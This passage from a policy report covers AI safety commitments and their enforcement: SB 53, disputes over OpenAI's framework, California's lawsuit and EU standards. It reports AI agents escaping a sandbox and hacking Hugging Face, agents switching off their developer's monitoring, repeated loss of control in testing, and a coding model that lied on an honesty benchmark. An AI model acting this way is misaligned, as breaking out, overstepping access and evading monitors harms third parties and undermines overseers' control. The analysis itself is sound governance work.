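The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor calls for rules, partly so that careless auditors can't undercut careful ones. Both have a commercial interest in such rules, but the danger is real, because a company that wants an easy audit can look for a lenient firm.

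Parts of a system for outside checks exist. Desai points to a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a certification body, that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They may settle on common rules for auditors, but they would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

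Finding auditors everyone trusts may also be difficult. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety. Commercial audit firms lack those ties, but they depend on fees from the companies they audit.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says important questions remain unanswered. The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by giving an external auditor a defined role in each company's oversight. But Trump called it only "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a means of enforcing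 it. The audit is voluntary, unlike one required by state law. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders will learn only that an audit took place unless the companies also publish the findings.

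## Making a commitment legally binding

A company that ignores the White House accord faces no legal penalty. Governments have three main ways to make a safety promise legally binding, and they differ in who writes the technical content. California lets each company write its own safety rules and can fine it for breaking them. Consumer-protection law has no technical rules for AI, but officials can use it to sue a company whose assurances mislead the public. The European Union passes laws in general terms and asks standards bodies to write the tests.

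### California makes companies follow their own rules

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", the companies that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives them these duties:

| Duty | Timing |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review at least once a year |
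| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report that summarises the model's risk assessments and their results | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
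| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Always |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty can be up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. This protection matters because the public will see little of what companies tell the state. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

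The legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluators, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

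A company can also change the rules in its framework. It could loosen them, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the model with rules that no longer applied.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts models into risk tiers from 1 to 3.

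In September the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four risks, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

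The framework's wording leaves room for both sides.

| Wording | Reading that favours the Midas Project | Reading that favours OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | Tiers are the normal method, so OpenAI needs a reason to skip them | OpenAI decides when tiers are appropriate |
| "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Staff must compare every model with the tiers | The comparison can stay internal |
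| "We also publish details of these assessments" | The tier is the most important detail | OpenAI chooses which details to publish |

The accusation is weakest on harmful manipulation. The framework calls OpenAI's approach to it "exploratory" and defines no risk tiers for it, so there was no tier to assign. SB 53 also doesn't include manipulation among its catastrophic risks.

The dispute over cyberattacks is mostly about labels. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of that rating closely matches Tier 3 in the newer document, so a reader can work out the tier from the rating.

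Loss of control is more serious, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. SB 53 requires a company to publish the results of assessments made under its legal framework, which leads to a dilemma:

1. The framework commits OpenAI to evaluating the models it covers before deployment, and loss of control is one of the risks it lists.
2. If OpenAI made that assessment, the law required it to publish a summary and the result.
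3. If it did not, it failed to follow its framework.

OpenAI could resolve the dilemma by showing that it published the substance under another heading. For example, the Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, and the newer document treats self-improvement as part of loss of control. But OpenAI did not identify such a result in its reply to *Fortune*.

The Midas Project's accusation is not a legal finding. If the Attorney General sued and won, and the court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If the court instead counted each missing tier for the three risks that have them, the maximum would be $9 million (3 releases × 3 risks × $1 million). Even $9 million would be only about 0.001% of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation from earlier in the year.

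OpenAI and the Midas Project had a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the rating should have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the wording in its own safety framework was "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks.

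### Why it pays to promise little

Under SB 53, each specific promise a company makes gives the Attorney General another thing to check, so a company can comply without much effort by making only a few vague ones.

Anthropic seems to have responded to this incentive. Just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic then loosened in February.

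A company takes a greater legal risk by promising a specific number than by making a vague promise. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. With the law in force, a cautious lawyer would advise xAI to replace the limit with a promise that its models will be "acceptably honest", which the company could try to defend at almost any score.

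Companies made vague commitments even before SB 53 gave them a reason to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" were often not tied to measurable conditions. SB 53 does not penalise this vagueness.

Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The news site The Paypers reports that it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

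The Illinois audits should make breaches harder to hide, but they won't necessarily make the promises stronger. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its legal framework would probably pass the company, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

### The hack that nobody had to report

OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. California officials said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reason is in the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

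| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face hack |
| --- | --- |
| Someone steals or tampers with model weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but all the conditions have to hold |

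Under the first definition, if a foreign spy copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone was hurt.

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that those did not trigger SB 53 either. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead.

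OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face hack but not agents switching off OpenAI's own monitoring, a behaviour OpenAI disclosed in October, because no other organisation's data are at risk.

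### Suing over misleading assurances

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack under laws that don't mention AI. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two statutes:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody proves an intention to deceive.
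- **Section 3494 of the Civil Code** allows public officials to take action to end a public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of developing models is one because it endangers the public.

The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, monitored them robustly, and kept them in sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to prevent a breakout. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, ignored evidence that its defences were inadequate, and broke its internal policies.

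No court has ruled on any of this, and the claims do not all have the same standing.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it |
| OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The complaint attributes this to OpenAI's own statement to the Attorney General's office |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of a breakout in the preceding weeks | Allegation |
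| OpenAI's assurances misled customers and the public | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

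OpenAI's legal framework contains a similar assurance: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outgoing connections] by default." Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it kept this promise, because the sentence describes how it sets up its systems, and the sandbox existed even though the agents broke out. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can consider what the public would have understood, and many readers would take the sentence to mean that the sandbox works.

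A vague assurance therefore protects a company less here than it does under SB 53. A company can still protect itself by making no assurances, since it is hard to mislead people without promising them something. But that would not defeat the nuisance claim, which depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what it said.

The penalties could also be larger than they look. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 of these penalties, but a court may count one misleading message as many violations if it reached many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Bonta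 also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to change them.

Other plaintiffs are suing under similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its own ban on deceptive practices, and its suit also alleges a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Four days before Bonta's suit, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on a series of incidents in which agents acted without human control. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the Attorney General because they must show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice.

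CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

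The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and impose penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook had told users they could control who saw their information. A 2012 FTC order bound the company to specific privacy duties, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The order turned a general assurance about privacy into enforceable requirements, but they applied to only one company, and the penalty came seven years later.

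### Europe asks standards bodies to write the tests

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It listed seven "requirements" but included no test for whether a system had met any of them. Two other groups have since rewritten the passage on biased data from one of these requirements, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness".

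| Stage | Who writes it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | Academics, companies and civil society groups | "Identifiable and discriminatory bias should be removed in the collection phase where possible" |
| AI Act, Article 10, 2024 | The European Parliament and the member states | Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them |
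| Draft standard prEN 18283 | A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it is about as open to interpretation as the data-protection duty in Article 25 of the GDPR. Article 10 requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on 10,000 past applications, 800 of them from people over 55. If that age group makes up 20% of current applicants, a proportionate dataset would include 2,000 of their applications. Two assessors could disagree on whether 800 is sufficient.

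A standard could settle this by requiring the company to compare those shares, test the tool's accuracy for each age group and justify any gap above a stated limit. The committee would still have to choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report from 2021, describes several but doesn't choose one for every use. A standard that covers hiring, credit and border control probably can't set a single limit. It may have to set requirements for how developers work instead, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does.

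Once the Commission cites the finished standard, following it will bring a presumption of compliance, as with web accessibility. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for several reasons:

- The Commission made the request before legislators had agreed the final text of the act.
- Product standards usually deal with physical safety, and the committee had little experience of writing tests for fundamental rights.
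- It could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission's research centre found that these often focus on risks to the organisation, whereas the act protects people affected by the system.
- Members are mostly volunteers or employees of interested companies, and they have to reach consensus before national bodies comment and vote.

The first of the draft standards written for the act reached public comment in October 2025, and it covered quality management, not bias. That month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote if the earlier one was positive.

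Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk duties start only once standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they weren't. Legislators preferred fixed dates, and the digital omnibus on AI amended the act to include them.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of general-purpose models must meet the act's duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
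| The Commission can fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, must comply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys, must comply | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 10 will therefore apply to hiring tools from December 2027 even if the standard on bias isn't ready. If it isn't, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", or companies would have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means.

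### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The act's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, before harmonised standards were ready, so the EU used a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about a thousand participants, including the companies concerned, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help demonstrate that they comply with the act, but signing doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

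The Code's safety chapter, written by people outside the companies, names four risks that every signatory must assess. It requires measurable risk tiers for each, but lets companies define them. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as the public summary of its safety policy under the Code, covers the same four risks but has no tiers for manipulation. Unless OpenAI's full policy contains them, this omission may be a bigger problem under EU rules than under California law.

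The Code is also stricter about incidents. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, whether or not anyone was injured. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who should write the detail?

Each approach has a different weakness.

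| | Company framework (SB 53) | Law against misleading promises | Harmonised standard (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | As much as the company chooses | Little until a court rules | Potentially high, and the same for everyone |
| Speed | In force three months after signature | Already in force, but a case can take years | More than four years from the request to the first high-risk duties |
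| Expertise | The developer's own staff | Judges, helped by expert witnesses | A committee with many members from industry |
| Risk of capture by industry | The company writes its own duties | Companies don't write the law, but can limit their promises | Companies can dominate the committee |

Capture is a problem for standards as well as for company frameworks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the European AI standards committee in January 2025 and found that just over half came from companies or consultancies. Committee members at least have to persuade each other, including competitors and national delegations, whereas a company can write its own framework without persuading anyone outside it.

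Gallagher points to American accounting as an alternative. A non-profit board with technical expertise writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees it, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop ways to achieve them.

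Such bodies may be hard to staff with people who have no ties to the labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, reports that one of its contributors has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports.

The same guide makes the best case for leaving the details unspecified. Lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Dean Ball, one of the guide's advisers and the contributor now at OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological weapons support his argument, because a law that had used those tests as its threshold would now depend on uninformative results.

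That argument is much stronger for loss of control than for bias in hiring, where American agencies have used a rough numerical test since 1978. Although it justifies leaving out numbers, California could still require every company to publish a result for each risk in its framework, or explain why it has none, without knowing which test is best. Such a rule would have made the dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers easy to settle.

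OpenAI now says that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework and finds that it relies on measurements that don't exist yet. There are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control or self-improvement, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A federal body would develop these methods later, together with the companies it measures. The institute's main worry is that Congress could override the state laws before the methods are ready, which would remove the state rules before the federal ones work.
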